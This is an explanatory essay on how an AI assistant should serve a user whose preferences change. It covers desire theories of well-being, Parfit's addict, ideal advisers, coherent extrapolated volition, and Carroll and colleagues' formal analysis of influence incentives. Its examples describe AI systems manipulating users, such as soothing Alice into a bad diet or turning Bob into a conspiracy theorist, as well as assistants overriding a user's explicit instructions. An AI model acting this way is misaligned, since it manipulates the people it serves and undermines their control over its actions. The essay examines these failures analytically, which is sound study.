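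Suppose Mara's want for the episode has a strength of 6. On Wednesday she will want a clear head and some patience with her pupils, with a combined strength of 10. If the assistant plays the episode, the total is 6 − 10 = −4, and if it refuses, the total is −6 + 10 = +4. So indulging Mara can harm her overall even if every satisfied want is good for her.

Mara also wants to run her own evenings, and that want counts in the sum like any other. If its strength is s, playing the episode scores −4 + s and refusing scores 4 − s, so the assistant should play the episode whenever s is greater than 4. Mill would have disliked this defense of her freedom because it holds only while she cares enough about that freedom.

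The guitar needs a different explanation. Heathwood counts a want as satisfied only if the person still has it when she gets the thing. Borrowing an image from Henry Sidgwick, he compares things that people stop wanting once they have them to Dead Sea apples, which turn to ashes in the mouth. If Mara had lost interest by the time the guitar arrived, getting it did her no good, and spending the money on it may have kept her from getting something else she wanted.

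The assistant can't rely on choosing whatever Mara won't regret. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) imagines choosing between a party and an evening at home with *King Lear*. He would regret neither choice, so a test based on regret implies that each evening is better than the other. Parfit suggests comparing how strongly he would favor each choice after making it. If he would be mildly glad of the party and very glad of the play, the play gives him the better evening. Mara, by contrast, complains whatever happens, but the same comparison applies. If she minds the late nights more than the refusals, the assistant should refuse.

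### The addict with an endless supply

In his best-known objection to adding up wants, Parfit imagines telling someone who believes in it that he will improve her life by injecting her with an addictive drug. Every morning she will wake with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The craving becomes painful only if it goes unmet for an hour, and he will give her all the supplies she needs. The injections bring no pleasure, and the rest of her life goes on as before. She would rather not be an addict, and she will always regret becoming one, but much less strongly than she wants each morning's dose.

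Suppose that over an ordinary year Mara satisfies wants worth 2,600 and fails to satisfy wants worth 600, for a total of 2,000. If she also has 365 cravings for the drug, each with a strength of 10, and satisfies them all, they add 3,650. If her wish to be free of the drug has a strength of 1 every day, it subtracts 365. Her total for the year is then 5,285, so this theory implies that Parfit made her better off by addicting her.

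The result is harder to accept if the drug also dulls every other interest, so that Mara wants only the injections and an end to them. The cravings still score 3,650, more than the 2,000 for her richer life. Her regret would need a daily strength of more than 4.5 to change the result. An assistant that maximized this total would have a reason to give her strong, frequent wants that are easy to satisfy, and if it understood her perfectly, it would know how to do so.

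Parfit argues against excluding wants that a person would prefer not to have, an approach that Frankfurt's discussion of the unwilling addict seems to suggest. Someone in agony strongly wants the agony to stop, but would also prefer not to have that want, since without it the sensation would not be painful. Excluding the want would therefore imply that her agony couldn't be bad for her.

He proposes counting only global preferences, which concern a person's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. Before the injection Mara prefers not to become an addict, and afterward she prefers to stop being one. The drug frustrates both preferences. Her daily cravings don't count separately, because she has already considered them when forming her view of the addiction. The drug therefore makes her life worse, however strong the cravings are.

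The German philosopher Christoph Fehige gives another reason to reject the offer. His position, antifrustrationism, holds that creating a want and then satisfying it leaves a person as well off as if she had never had the want. Only frustrated wants affect the total, so the satisfied cravings count for zero and her regret counts against the drug. The table applies all three methods to the invented figures.

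| Method | Ordinary year | Ordinary year plus the drug | Drug that dulls everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up all wants | 2,000 | 5,285 | 3,285 |
| Count only frustrated wants | −600 | −965 | −365 |
| Use Mara's global preference | She prefers this | She rejects this | She rejects this |

Fehige's method gives the intuitive answer about Parfit's drug but not about the crueler drug that dulls Mara's wants. Her dulled year has fewer frustrations than her ordinary year because she wants so little, and the method doesn't count the friendships and teaching in her ordinary year in its favor. One could reply that the wants the drug destroyed should still count as frustrated, but that requires a theory of how to treat wants people no longer have. Without one, an assistant that followed Fehige would have some reason to talk Mara out of her ambitions, though it would have no reason to create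 new cravings in her.

Global preferences give the intuitive answer in both cases, but they are hard to define precisely. Heathwood points out in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”* that each morning's injection is also a part of the addict's life. If she considers that part as a whole, her craving for it would seem to count as a global preference. Broad preferences also don't always last. Mara's limit of one episode a night was a preference about her evenings in general, but she abandoned it the first time an episode ended on a cliffhanger.

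Heathwood also doubts that Parfit's addict is badly off. Someone who wants an injection, notices that she is getting it and still wants it would normally enjoy it. Parfit's own theory of pleasure supports this, since it treats an experience as pleasant when the person wants it while having it. If the injections are pleasant and harmless, the addiction resembles a fondness for morning coffee. Heathwood compares the addict's dislike of her condition to the aversion to innocent pleasures that a religious upbringing can leave. It would be best to lose the aversion, but if she can't, she is still better off with the pleasures than without them.

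The comparison with coffee works well for a drug that does no other harm. It works less well for the drug that dulls everything, because coffee doesn't dull the rest of the drinker's life. *Which Desires Are Relevant To Well‐being?* (Heathwood, 2019) offers a partial answer. It distinguishes being disposed to pursue something from being genuinely attracted to it, and counts only attraction. If the addict is merely driven to inject herself, her 365 cravings are left out of the sum. If the injections really attract her, Heathwood seems committed to calling the dulled year the better one. Similarly, by the third episode Mara may be gripped by the story, or she may just not have turned the television off, and an assistant would have to know which before it could do the sum.

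Parfit has another objection to scoring a life by adding up the good in it. He would prefer fifty excellent years to an unlimited number of years that were barely worth living, yet if each drab day adds a little, the drab life eventually scores higher. Heathwood thinks the drab life might be better. Most people would prefer a life twice as long as the excellent one and 95% as good at each moment, and they would presumably prefer another doubling on the same terms. Each step multiplies the total by 2 × 0.95 = 1.9. After ninety steps, each year is only about 1% as good as a year in the original life, but every step looked like an improvement. Someone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the steps, or deny that a series of improvements must end in something better than the start.

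An assistant can't give Mara endless years, but it could fill the years she has with small satisfactions, and if there were enough of them, that life would have the higher sum. Heathwood's argument for the drab life doesn't settle whether this would be good for her, because it relies on her getting twice as much life at every step.

### Whether adding up would satisfy Mara

An assistant that added up Mara's wants would prevent some of her regret. It would refuse the episode on Tuesday, unless she cared a great deal about deciding for herself, and it would let her stay out for a party that was worth the headache. She would still be angry on the nights it refused, even though the sum included her frustration.

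Her revisions would also continue, but they would have less effect, because Wednesday's instruction to refuse would be one want among thousands rather than an order. She might find that worse, because at present she can change what the assistant does by telling it to do something else. An assistant that adds up the wants of her whole life might give her new instruction little weight and carry on as before.

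Once the assistant began to overrule her, blame would probably shift toward it, as the Zurich experiments on delegated choices would predict. She could also ask why it gave her sleep a weight of 10 and her evening a weight of 6. If it answered that those were the strengths of her wants, she would have no way to check.

### What an informed person would want

Sidgwick gave an early version of the alternative. He suggested that a person's good on the whole is what they would want now if they accurately foresaw and fully imagined all the consequences of everything they could do. Parfit points out that Sidgwick went on to reject this account, which people who quote it seldom notice. Sidgwick thought that even a fully informed person might want something irrational.

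Richard Brandt turned the idea into a procedure in 1979 and called it "cognitive psychotherapy", though it involves no therapist. The person repeatedly confronts a desire with the relevant facts, as vividly as possible and at the right time, and the desires that survive are the rational ones. The assistant's reminder to Mara on Tuesday fell well short of this because it only mentioned a plan. Under Brandt's procedure, she would repeatedly picture the classroom at half past seven while her finger was still over the button. If she still wanted the episode after that, the want would be rational by Brandt's test.

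Peter Railton recognized in 1986 that a person's fully informed self might be in too different a position for its wants to be much help to her. A fully informed Mara knows how the crime series ends, so she has no reason to watch it, but that doesn't show that the real Mara should stop watching. Railton would instead ask what the informed Mara, thinking about the real Mara's situation, would want the real Mara to want. The informed Mara is then an adviser rather than a model to imitate, so philosophers call accounts of this kind ideal-adviser theories.

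The best-known version of this view in AI alignment is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces it with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B, so granting his request would not help him. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B, because he would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was.

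Few cases are that easy, so the AI needs a procedure for working out a volition. It begins with a detailed model of how the person makes decisions. It then changes the model in stages and observes what the changed person would choose:

1. The person knows more, so that Fred knows which box holds the diamond.
2. The person thinks faster, and considers plans and arguments that would otherwise take weeks to work through.
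3. The person becomes more like the person he wishes he were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. The AI finds that his real motive is hatred, which Fred himself believes is never a reason to kill. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so the AI doesn't count the killing as part of his volition.
4. The person grows up further in the company of others, since people don't develop their values alone in a padded cell.

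Yudkowsky designed CEV for all of humanity, and the word "coherent" refers mainly to agreement between people's extrapolated wishes. The AI acts where those wishes agree and otherwise leaves options open. In a forum post, *Alignment*, Oleg Trott independently proposed a version for one person, in which the AI does what that person would have wanted after careful thought. A commenter replied that he had reinvented CEV without the coherence. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* examines a similar single-person version and notes an advantage over the philosophers' theories. Railton was trying to define what is good for a person, so an error in his account is an error about what that good is. Personal CEV is only a way for an AI to estimate a person's good, and an estimate can be useful without being perfect.

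Yudkowsky names several ways extrapolation can go wrong, including "spread", when a person's volition is unpredictable, and "muddle", when it contradicts itself. His example of muddle is someone who would not want a banana if he got one, but would complain indignantly if he didn't. Mara feels much the same about bedtime. When spread and muddle are too great, Yudkowsky's young AI leaves the problem pending instead of guessing, and either calls a programmer or shuts itself down safely. This is sensible for a machine about to reshape the world, but an AI that leaves Mara's request pending at eleven at night has in effect refused her the episode.

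Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, gives more practical advice about people whose preferences are inconsistent. Its example is someone who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper could offer all three at once, serve whichever the person would enjoy most, or let the person choose and just make sure that nothing is poisonous. The helper could also explain that the preferences are circular and ask what the person would like done about it.

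That last suggestion would suit Mara. The assistant could show her the whole week on Sunday afternoon and ask her for a rule. But the timing isn't neutral, because with no episode immediately on offer, she will probably favor early nights, as she did on Monday. Extrapolation has a similar difficulty. Arbital includes greater self-control among the improvements, and acknowledges that this raises the question of which parts of a person ought to control which others. If a more self-controlled Mara is by definition one who keeps to Monday's plan, the AI has chosen her Monday preference over her Tuesday one before extrapolating anything.

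### Whether there is an ideal adviser

In a 1988 critique of Brandt's definition of the good, the philosopher David Velleman argued that people can represent the same fact in many ways, and that different representations can produce different desires. The assistant could describe Wednesday morning as a mild headache, or show Mara the face of a pupil she is about to snap at. It could describe the episode as forty minutes of television, or as the only part of Tuesday that belonged to her. All four representations are accurate. Brandt asks for ideal vividness, but vivid pictures of the classroom and the sofa produce opposing desires, and the assistant has to decide how long Mara looks at each.

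In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel argues that the whole approach is unworkable because nobody could have all the relevant knowledge at once. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of the debate, sets out Sobel's argument by considering different ways an adviser could learn about the lives it compares. If it only reads about them, it will miss whatever a person can learn only by living them. If it lives them one after another, each life may change how it reacts to the next, so the verdict may depend on the order. If it forgets each life before beginning another, it will reach a separate verdict from within each one, and nobody will be able to compare them. Sobel adds that an adviser used to near-perfect lives might judge a person living an ordinary human life better off dead.

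Connie Rosati raises a different worry, described in Norlin's (1995) review of her paper. An adviser must be able to empathize with people to understand how it hurts them when a friend bluntly lists their faults. But the person it advises may lack that empathy, and then the adviser's concern for her friends may mean nothing to her. Rosati compares this to telling someone who hates chocolate to order chocolate pie because an imaginary version of her who loves chocolate would want it.

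Rosati also argues that a single adviser could not fully appreciate very different lives. Trying licorice ice cream instead of peach doesn't change a person's character, but choosing between a life of sympathy and a life of indifference to others means choosing which sensibilities to develop. Fully appreciating either life seems to require already being a certain sort of person. An adviser that could appreciate both would have to be so adaptable that it had no character of its own on which to base a preference. Norlin thinks this shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that it is impossible.

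The most effective reply is to require less of the adviser. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply to full information, and that an adviser who knew everything the person herself was capable of learning might avoid them. Gwern similarly rejects the requirement that an adviser never err, since no moral theory could meet it in every imaginable case. This weaker standard is enough for Mara, because nobody has to live out two complete lives to advise her about a bedtime. The objections have more force against an AI that advises her on whether to leave teaching or have children, and people might be most tempted to consult a perfect adviser about those choices.

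In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky denies that the right verdict on a life is always the one a person would reach by living it. If he became addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a wonderful idea, but he doesn't regard that as a reason for an AI to give him any. He would have the AI judge possible futures by his present values, including his present concern for the people he might become. This avoids the problem of order, because the adviser doesn't have to live the lives. It also weakens the worry about despising ordinary life, if the adviser accurately models what the real person would enjoy. But it doesn't settle which present values the adviser should use when those values change, as Mara's did between Tuesday night and Wednesday morning.

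In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Gerald Beaulieu argues that people's ideals about who to become are part of what motivates them now, so an adviser who shares those ideals is less of a stranger than Rosati suggests. This seems right about someone who already wishes she were kinder, but it gives the adviser little standing with someone who doesn't.

David Enoch's objection is harder to answer: if wanting something is what makes it good for a person, it is unclear why anyone should correct her wants before granting them. Charging a watch's battery makes sense because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and there would be no reason to improve the watch. One answer is to treat informed preferences as evidence of a good that exists independently of them, which Fumagalli, in *A defence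 of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare*, calls the evidential account. This explains why wants should be corrected, but it gives up the idea that well-being consists in preference satisfaction, which is much of what the defender of the view set out to keep.

The replies to Trott's post apply a version of the problem of order to AI. One objection in them is that a person's mood when she hears an argument can affect whether she accepts it, so small accidents could lead the same person to different final values. Another commenter suggested extrapolating only a moderate distance, such as to someone twice as smart who thinks for ten times as long, and treating CEV as a signpost rather than a destination. That should make the result more stable, but the designers, not the extrapolated person, would then choose how far to extrapolate.

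### The further the AI idealizes, the less she may recognize the result

Yudkowsky uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain a person's volition to her as she is now. At a short distance, she would readily agree with it once someone explained it. At a medium distance, she would need a long education before it seemed obvious. At a long distance, she would find it incomprehensible.

The more the assistant improves on Mara's judgment, the less reason she has to accept the result as hers. Suppose it tells her that she regrets four late nights in five, and she says she will go to bed. The assistant has extrapolated only a little from what she already thinks, and it hasn't overruled her, but good advice would have achieved the same thing. Now suppose the assistant works out that, after ten years of reflection, Mara would conclude that television had crowded out most of what she cared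 about. If it cancels her subscription tonight for that reason, she will see a machine enforcing a stranger's opinion.

Yudkowsky wrote that a helpful person should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. If the friend, Fred, has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his decision. But Yudkowsky did not think this rule would work for a genie. He thought a genie would be little better than a murder weapon if it warned Fred that his wish would be fatal, then granted it because Fred told it to stop answering back.

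He also proposed that distant future selves should have more power to forbid than to command. If there were an 80% chance that they would greatly value cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand, that might not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it would be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. On this principle, the assistant would need much stronger grounds for making Mara practice the guitar than for withholding an episode. But Mara complains about being forbidden things, so the principle doesn't address her complaint. Yudkowsky, however, thought CEV should choose a small set of background rules for the world and leave the details of people's lives, such as bedtimes, alone. Arbital also says that CEV is far too difficult a target for anyone's first advanced AI.

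A more modest limit comes from work on Railton's test. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that an informed self could not want a person to have a desire that would be irrational for her to have. She must have some rational way of acquiring the desire, so the informed self's wishes for her can go only as far as the information it could reliably convey to her. An AI that accepted this limit would idealize Mara only as far as it could explain itself to her. It would still help Fred, who needs only one sentence about the boxes, and someone about to sign a contract she has misread.

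It would do much less for Mara, who already has the facts. The assistant could remind her of her past regrets and describe the morning vividly. If she still asks for the episode, an assistant that does no more than explain will play it, and she may regret it as before. An assistant that goes further can prevent the regret only by acting on reasons she has rejected or couldn't follow.

Extrapolation deals well with the part of Mara's regret that comes from ignorance. Yudkowsky says of his proposal that "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now," and Fred would have nothing to regret once he had the right box. Mara would still object under either rule. In the assistant's model, a wiser Mara might think everything through, settle on a bedtime and stop revising her instructions. The real Mara hasn't done that thinking, so she will keep changing her instructions, and the assistant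 now has a reason to disregard them. She will also have a new complaint if the assistant tells her on Wednesday that a wiser version of herself approved the refusal, because she can't check this without going through the years of reflection that the assistant only simulated.

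## The view that changing preferences leave no single target

Adding up Mara's preferences over her life and asking what a wiser Mara would want both assume that she has one set of wants. That is doubtful, because she ranked the same late night and the same guitar differently from one day to the next. Some philosophers and computer scientists conclude that "satisfy Mara's preferences" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the time at which her preferences count. If they are right, the assistant had several targets on Tuesday and could not have met them all, however well it understood her.

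### Wants that a person no longer has

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, asks whether people have any reason to satisfy wants they have lost. Some wants lapse harmlessly because they depend on the person still having them. Someone who plans to swim when the moon rises, for example, usually wants to do so only if she still feels like swimming then. Parfit also describes a want without this condition. He imagines meeting a stranger on a train, hearing about her ambitions and strongly wanting her to succeed, although he knows that they will never meet again and that his concern will fade. Mara's instruction on Wednesday morning is also unconditional. She tells the assistant to refuse because she expects to ask, so her asking can't cancel the instruction.

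Parfit's best example comes from his own life. Between the ages of seven and twenty-four, he wanted above all to be a poet, and he wanted this even if he were later to lose the desire. He did lose it, though he never decided that poetry mattered less. If wants from every period of a life count equally, then as an older man he had a strong reason to write poems he had no desire to write. He thought most people would find this hard to believe.

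But if a want can be ignored simply because it is past, it may also be possible to ignore one simply because it has not begun, and then it is unclear why Mara on Tuesday should care what she will want on Wednesday. An assistant that adds up her wants over her whole life has to count Wednesday's wants in full on Tuesday, and the reason for doing so must not also imply that Parfit should write poems because he once wanted to.

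Perhaps a lost want stops counting when the person has rejected the values behind it. Parfit finds this plausible, but he points out that it applies to future wants too. In an example he borrows from Thomas Nagel, a young man values sex, spontaneity and risk, but believes that in twenty years he will value security, status and wealth. To give both sets of values equal weight, he would have to plan partly around ideals that he now considers worthless. Parfit thinks this is irrational, and that on questions of value people must give priority to what they accept now. An assistant that followed him would favor Mara's present wants over her past and future ones, at least when her values had changed. This doesn't settle the guitar case, because Mara lost interest without ever deciding that music was worthless.

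Philosophers still disagree about whether people have reason to satisfy their past desires. Luper, in *Past Desires and the Dead*, doubts Parfit's argument that people have no reason to fulfill desires they no longer care about. Brandt thought in 1992 that it would be strange for someone to base a decision partly on what he wanted ten years earlier.

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, tests Brandt's claim with the case of Bill, who has spent his adult life proud of facing death without religion. On his deathbed, Bill is terrified and wants a priest. If past wants don't count, he should call one, and many people find that hard to accept. Brandt replied that one could dismiss the new want because it is not "ideal". Pettigrew points out that this would leave Bill with no wants to guide his choice, since Brandt has already excluded the old ones.

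Pettigrew himself explains this by saying that Bill hasn't changed. Bill still values integrity more than comfort, but terror is interfering with his usual ability to act on his values. Pettigrew contrasts him with Brenda, an atheist who finds God in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà* and is fatally injured on the way home. She has changed, so she may call a priest.

This distinction might give the assistant a single target on Tuesday night. If Mara still values sleep more at eleven, and the series is only tempting her, then her preference never changed and the assistant satisfied a temptation instead. But the same explanation won't work for the guitar, because nobody is tempted into losing interest in something.

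### Giving each self a weight

Pettigrew thinks past wants sometimes deserve weight. His example is Blandine, who wanted for years to be a musician. She gave up time with friends to practice, and to study so that she could support herself. Then her values changed, and now she wants to study particle physics. The schoolwork she did for the sake of her music helped her get into university. Pettigrew argues that she may give some weight to what her earlier selves wanted, just as she might respect the wishes of a grandmother who had made sacrifices for her. He also defends the stronger principle that people who have justly benefited from certain sacrifices owe something to those who made them, including their own past selves.

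His general proposal is to treat a person as a group made up of her past, present and future selves, with the present self deciding for the group. Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, explains that he wrote the book after a long period of trying to decide whether to adopt a child. He knew that becoming a parent might change what he valued. For an option whose result is certain, his formula is

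V = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ

Each U is how good the result is according to one of the selves, and each α is the weight on that self. The weights add up to 1. If the result is uncertain, the person averages V over the possible results, using her present self's probabilities.

Suppose that on Friday Mara values having the guitar 8 units more than keeping the money, and on Saturday she values it 4 units less. If her Friday preference has weight w and her Saturday preference has weight 1 − w, the guitar's net value is 8w − 4(1 − w) = 12w − 4, so the assistant should order it if w is more than 1/3. But if Mara feels as she does on Saturday for the next ten years, and every day counts equally, her Friday preference hardly matters.

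The answer depends on the weights, and Pettigrew finds few rational constraints on them. He argues that a rational person doesn't have to weight her selves equally, because doing so could alienate her from her own decisions. He suggests giving more weight to selves who share memories, beliefs or values with the present one, or who have made sacrifices for it. Because these are only suggestions, two sensible people in Mara's position could choose different weights. Mara herself could choose different weights on different days, since in Pettigrew's scheme the present self does the weighting. The formula also assumes that an 8 on Friday and a 4 on Saturday are on the same scale, which many philosophers and economists dispute.

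In *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires*, Mariqueo-Russell leaves less to the person's discretion by making how much a desire matters depend on its average strength and how long the person has it. This would probably favor Mara's lasting wish to be rested over her brief passion for the guitar.

How long a want lasts is a less useful guide when the choice determines which wants a person will have. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist considers someone who will prefer being unmarried if she marries, and will prefer being married if she doesn't. Pettigrew describes a similar case, in which writing a novel would raise the writer's standards so far that she would wish she hadn't written it. If she didn't write it, she would keep her present standards and wish she had. Mara has a minor version of the same problem, since she complains whether the assistant plays the episode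 or refuses. Bykvist says the difficulty is to find a stable standard of well-being when that standard depends on unstable preferences.

### An assistant that can change what a person wants

In Pettigrew's examples, people's values change because of age, circumstances or their own choices. An AI assistant can also cause such changes. Carroll and colleagues examine the consequences in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They begin with Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better. She tells it to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard those instructions and help her order fast food. If it agrees, it puts her later preference above her earlier one, and if it refuses, it does the reverse. Mara creates the same problem when she cancels her Wednesday morning instruction that night.

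The example then departs from Mara's story. Suppose the developers trained the assistant to maximize Alice's future satisfaction, and during training it learned that soothing her worries about health satisfied her more than continually encouraging her to eat well. So it soothes her worries and supports her bad diet. Alice ends up truly satisfied, and she approves of how the assistant changed her. But her earlier self might have found the outcome horrifying and the assistant manipulative. Whether the assistant is aligned therefore depends on whether it is judged by her earlier preferences or her later ones.

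To analyze such cases, Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process, a standard model of a machine that acts step by step. At each step the machine takes an action and receives a score from one fixed function, and the world moves to a new state. The probability of each new state depends only on the present state and the action. The machine looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score.

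A Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, allows several scoring functions. It has five parts:

- S is the set of possible states of the world.
- Θ is the set of possible states of the person. A state θ includes anything that affects how she judges things, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- A is the set of actions the AI can take.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a, taken when the world is in state s and the person in state θ, leads to states s′ and θ′.
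- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that the person in state θ gives to that step.

T covers the person as well as the world, so the AI's action can change the preferences that person will use to judge its next action. Because each θ has its own scoring function, a person in one state can score what happens while she is in another. For example, Mara can have a firm view on Monday about what happens on Tuesday night, even if her preferences will have changed by then.

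A DR-MDP is "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best according to every scoring function the person could come to have. In symbols, no policy π maximizes the expected value of Σ R_θ(s, a, s′) over all steps for every reachable θ. Alice's case is ambiguous because she favors refusal in one state and fast food in the other.

One objection is that Alice has a single scoring function that takes her current state into account. Carroll and colleagues reply that this either means judging every step by the standards she has at that step, which is one contestable answer, or leaves open which standards to use. Another objection is that her shifting scores are just poor measurements of what she truly wants. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a single true scoring function exists. They argue that even if it did, nobody could recover it, because that would require either a perfect model of human biases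 or a person in an ideal state that no real person reaches.

The ambiguity would remain even if the AI understood the person perfectly, because it arises even when Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI knows every scoring function and how the person moves from one to another.

### When manipulation pays

Their main example concerns Bob. At each step an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him in his ordinary state or returns him to it. In his ordinary state, he rates a step −100 if the AI shows him conspiracy theories and +10 if it does nothing. As a conspiracy theorist, he rates a step +100 if the AI shows him conspiracy theories and −100 if it does nothing. The case is ambiguous because ordinary Bob wants the AI never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist, while Bob as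 a conspiracy theorist always wants to be shown them.

Suppose the AI judges each step by the standards Bob has at the time. If it influences him at each of H steps, the first step scores −100 and the other H − 1 steps score +100 each, for a total of 100 × (H − 2). Doing nothing scores 10H.

| Number of steps | Do nothing | Influence Bob every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
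| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Compared with not influencing the person, the AI loses 110 at the first step (−100 instead of +10) and gains 90 at every step after that. Over H steps, influencing the person scores higher when 100 × (H − 2) is greater than 10H, which is true from three steps onward. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases in which the change is permanent. If the changed person would give higher average scores in the long run than the unchanged person ever could, an AI that plans far enough ahead will do best by changing the person.

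They say an objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is best by that objective makes the person's wants develop differently than they would if the AI did nothing. The AI doesn't need to intend the change.

Such an incentive can exist even when every version of the person objects to being influenced. In another of their examples, a person initially scores inaction 5 and influence 0. After being influenced, she scores inaction 25 and influence 20. She prefers inaction by 5 points in both states. Over three steps, inaction earns 15, but influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because influence raises the scores she gives both options.

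Someone who thinks each moment should be judged by the person living through it could say that, if the numbers are right, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist is best for him. Carroll and colleagues answer that this assumes scores can be added up over time and compared between different versions of a person, and both assumptions are contested. Letting ordinary Bob strengthen his objection from −100 to −1,000 to protect himself wouldn't help, because conspiracy-theorist Bob could then raise his own score in return, and neither would have a reason to stop.

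They also describe a second case with the same scores. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but it would energize her, and then she would want the AI to nudge her even when she was tired. Many people who would protect Bob from the conspiracy theories would be tempted to let the trainer nudge Diana. No formula that uses only the scores can treat the two cases differently, so distinguishing them requires further information about what makes a change of preference legitimate.

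### Eight definitions of success

Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of alignment for a person whose wants can change. In the table, r(θ, t) is the score that the person in state θ gives to step t, and Σ is the sum over all steps. The person is in state θ(0) at the start, θ(t) at step t and θ(H) at the end. Under each definition, the AI maximizes the expected value of the corresponding formula.

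| Definition | What the AI aims for | Why it seems attractive | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ r(θ(t), t) | The person living through a moment should judge it | Rewards the AI for making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Σ r(θ(H), t) | People often judge best in hindsight | Ignores all earlier objections, so manipulating Bob pays even over a single step |
| Initial reward | Σ r(θ(0), t) | Ignoring later changes should remove the incentive to cause them | Can lock in a person's first wants, and can still change her |
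| Natural-shifts reward | Σ r(θ, t), averaged over the states she would probably be in at step t without the AI | Lets her develop at her own pace | Gives up on helping her develop further, and can still influence her |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ r(θ(t), t), provided her wants develop as they would without the AI | Rules out influence completely | May allow the AI to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | r(θ(t), t), one step at a time | An AI that ignores the future can't plan to change it | Some influence works in one step, and the AI becomes less capable |
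| Privileged reward | Σ r(θ*, t) for one chosen state θ* | One version of the person may be the right judge | Someone has to choose θ*, and the AI may still change her |
| ParetoUD | A policy that every θ rates at least as highly as inaction, and that no other such policy improves on for one θ without being worse for another | No version of the person does worse by her own standards | Inaction may be the only policy that qualifies |

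These correspond roughly to methods that developers use or have proposed. Recommender systems trained to maximize clicks over time resemble real-time reward, because people click on what they want at that moment. Training a chatbot on human ratings resembles final reward, because people rate an answer after it may have persuaded them. CEV, the extrapolation procedure from the last section, is a version of privileged reward, with the idealized self as θ*.

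Final reward has a counterpart in public policy. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that governments may "nudge" citizens toward choices that leave them better off as judged by themselves. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) discusses the worry that people may approve of a nudge only because it changed their values. Conspiracy-theorist Bob would likewise judge himself better off.

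A system that maximizes only immediate reward has no reason to change someone for later gain, which makes myopic reward look safer. Such a system can still favor clickbait, which gets a click now but reduces trust in the site later. Only a system that looks further ahead would account for that loss. Myopia is also hard to guarantee. Suppose a video site chooses each video to maximize the predicted length of the viewing session, then retrains its predictions on the results and repeats the process. Carroll and colleagues show that, if the predictions are accurate enough, this eventually leads to the same behavior as long-term planning.

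### The reluctant poet

Initial reward seems to avoid the problem with Bob, because an AI that scored everything by Bob's original standards would leave him alone. To show why it isn't safe in general, Carroll and colleagues adapt Parfit's recollection about poetry. In their example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to, and he would hate being a poet.

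Under initial reward, the assistant should push Derek into poetry and keep him there, because that is what he wanted at the start. This would drastically change his wants, and as a poet he would score each further step at −10, but initial reward ignores those later scores. Natural-shifts reward leads to the same result. Without the assistant, Derek would never try poetry and so would never lose his ambition, so only the ambitious Derek's scores count. Under real-time reward, the assistant would leave Derek alone but manipulate Bob.

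Parfit's own case was milder, because he lost interest in being a poet without becoming one. One could also argue that Derek should be pushed, because he wanted to write poetry even at the cost of his happiness. Carroll and colleagues allow that readers may disagree with their verdicts. Keeping Derek writing poetry for years after he has come to hate it is harder to defend.

Another of their examples is less likely but closer to Mara's endless revisions. Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always falls one unit short of his target. If the assistant makes him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three, he will drink two. Judged by his original wish, this is a complete success, since his score rises from −1 to 0. But Charlie is now anxious and disappointed at missing his new target, and he scores the result at −5.

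### Why the safest definition may allow only inaction

ParetoUD selects a policy without determining which self is right. It first requires unambiguous desirability, which means that every version of the person rates the AI's policy at least as highly as inaction. Among the policies that pass, it selects one that is Pareto efficient, so no other passing policy is better for one version without being worse for another.

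The definition works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher would all rank staying undecided as the worst outcome, so the AI may encourage either career. But the definition doesn't determine which one, and Taylor will prefer whichever career Taylor ends up choosing.

There is no such agreement in Bob's case. Every time the AI shows him conspiracy theories, ordinary Bob's total falls by 110, so the only policy the rule allows is to do nothing. Derek's AI also has to leave him alone. Diana's trainer has to let her keep scrolling, which many people would think too cautious. An assistant that followed this rule could still print Mara's worksheets, because no version of her would object, but it would be of little use in the disputes that make up her story.

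In her case it isn't even clear what would count as inaction. Ignoring her request can amount to refusing it, but if the television plays the next episode automatically, doing nothing grants it. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction can be hard to define and say that designers should be more careful about influence when it is.

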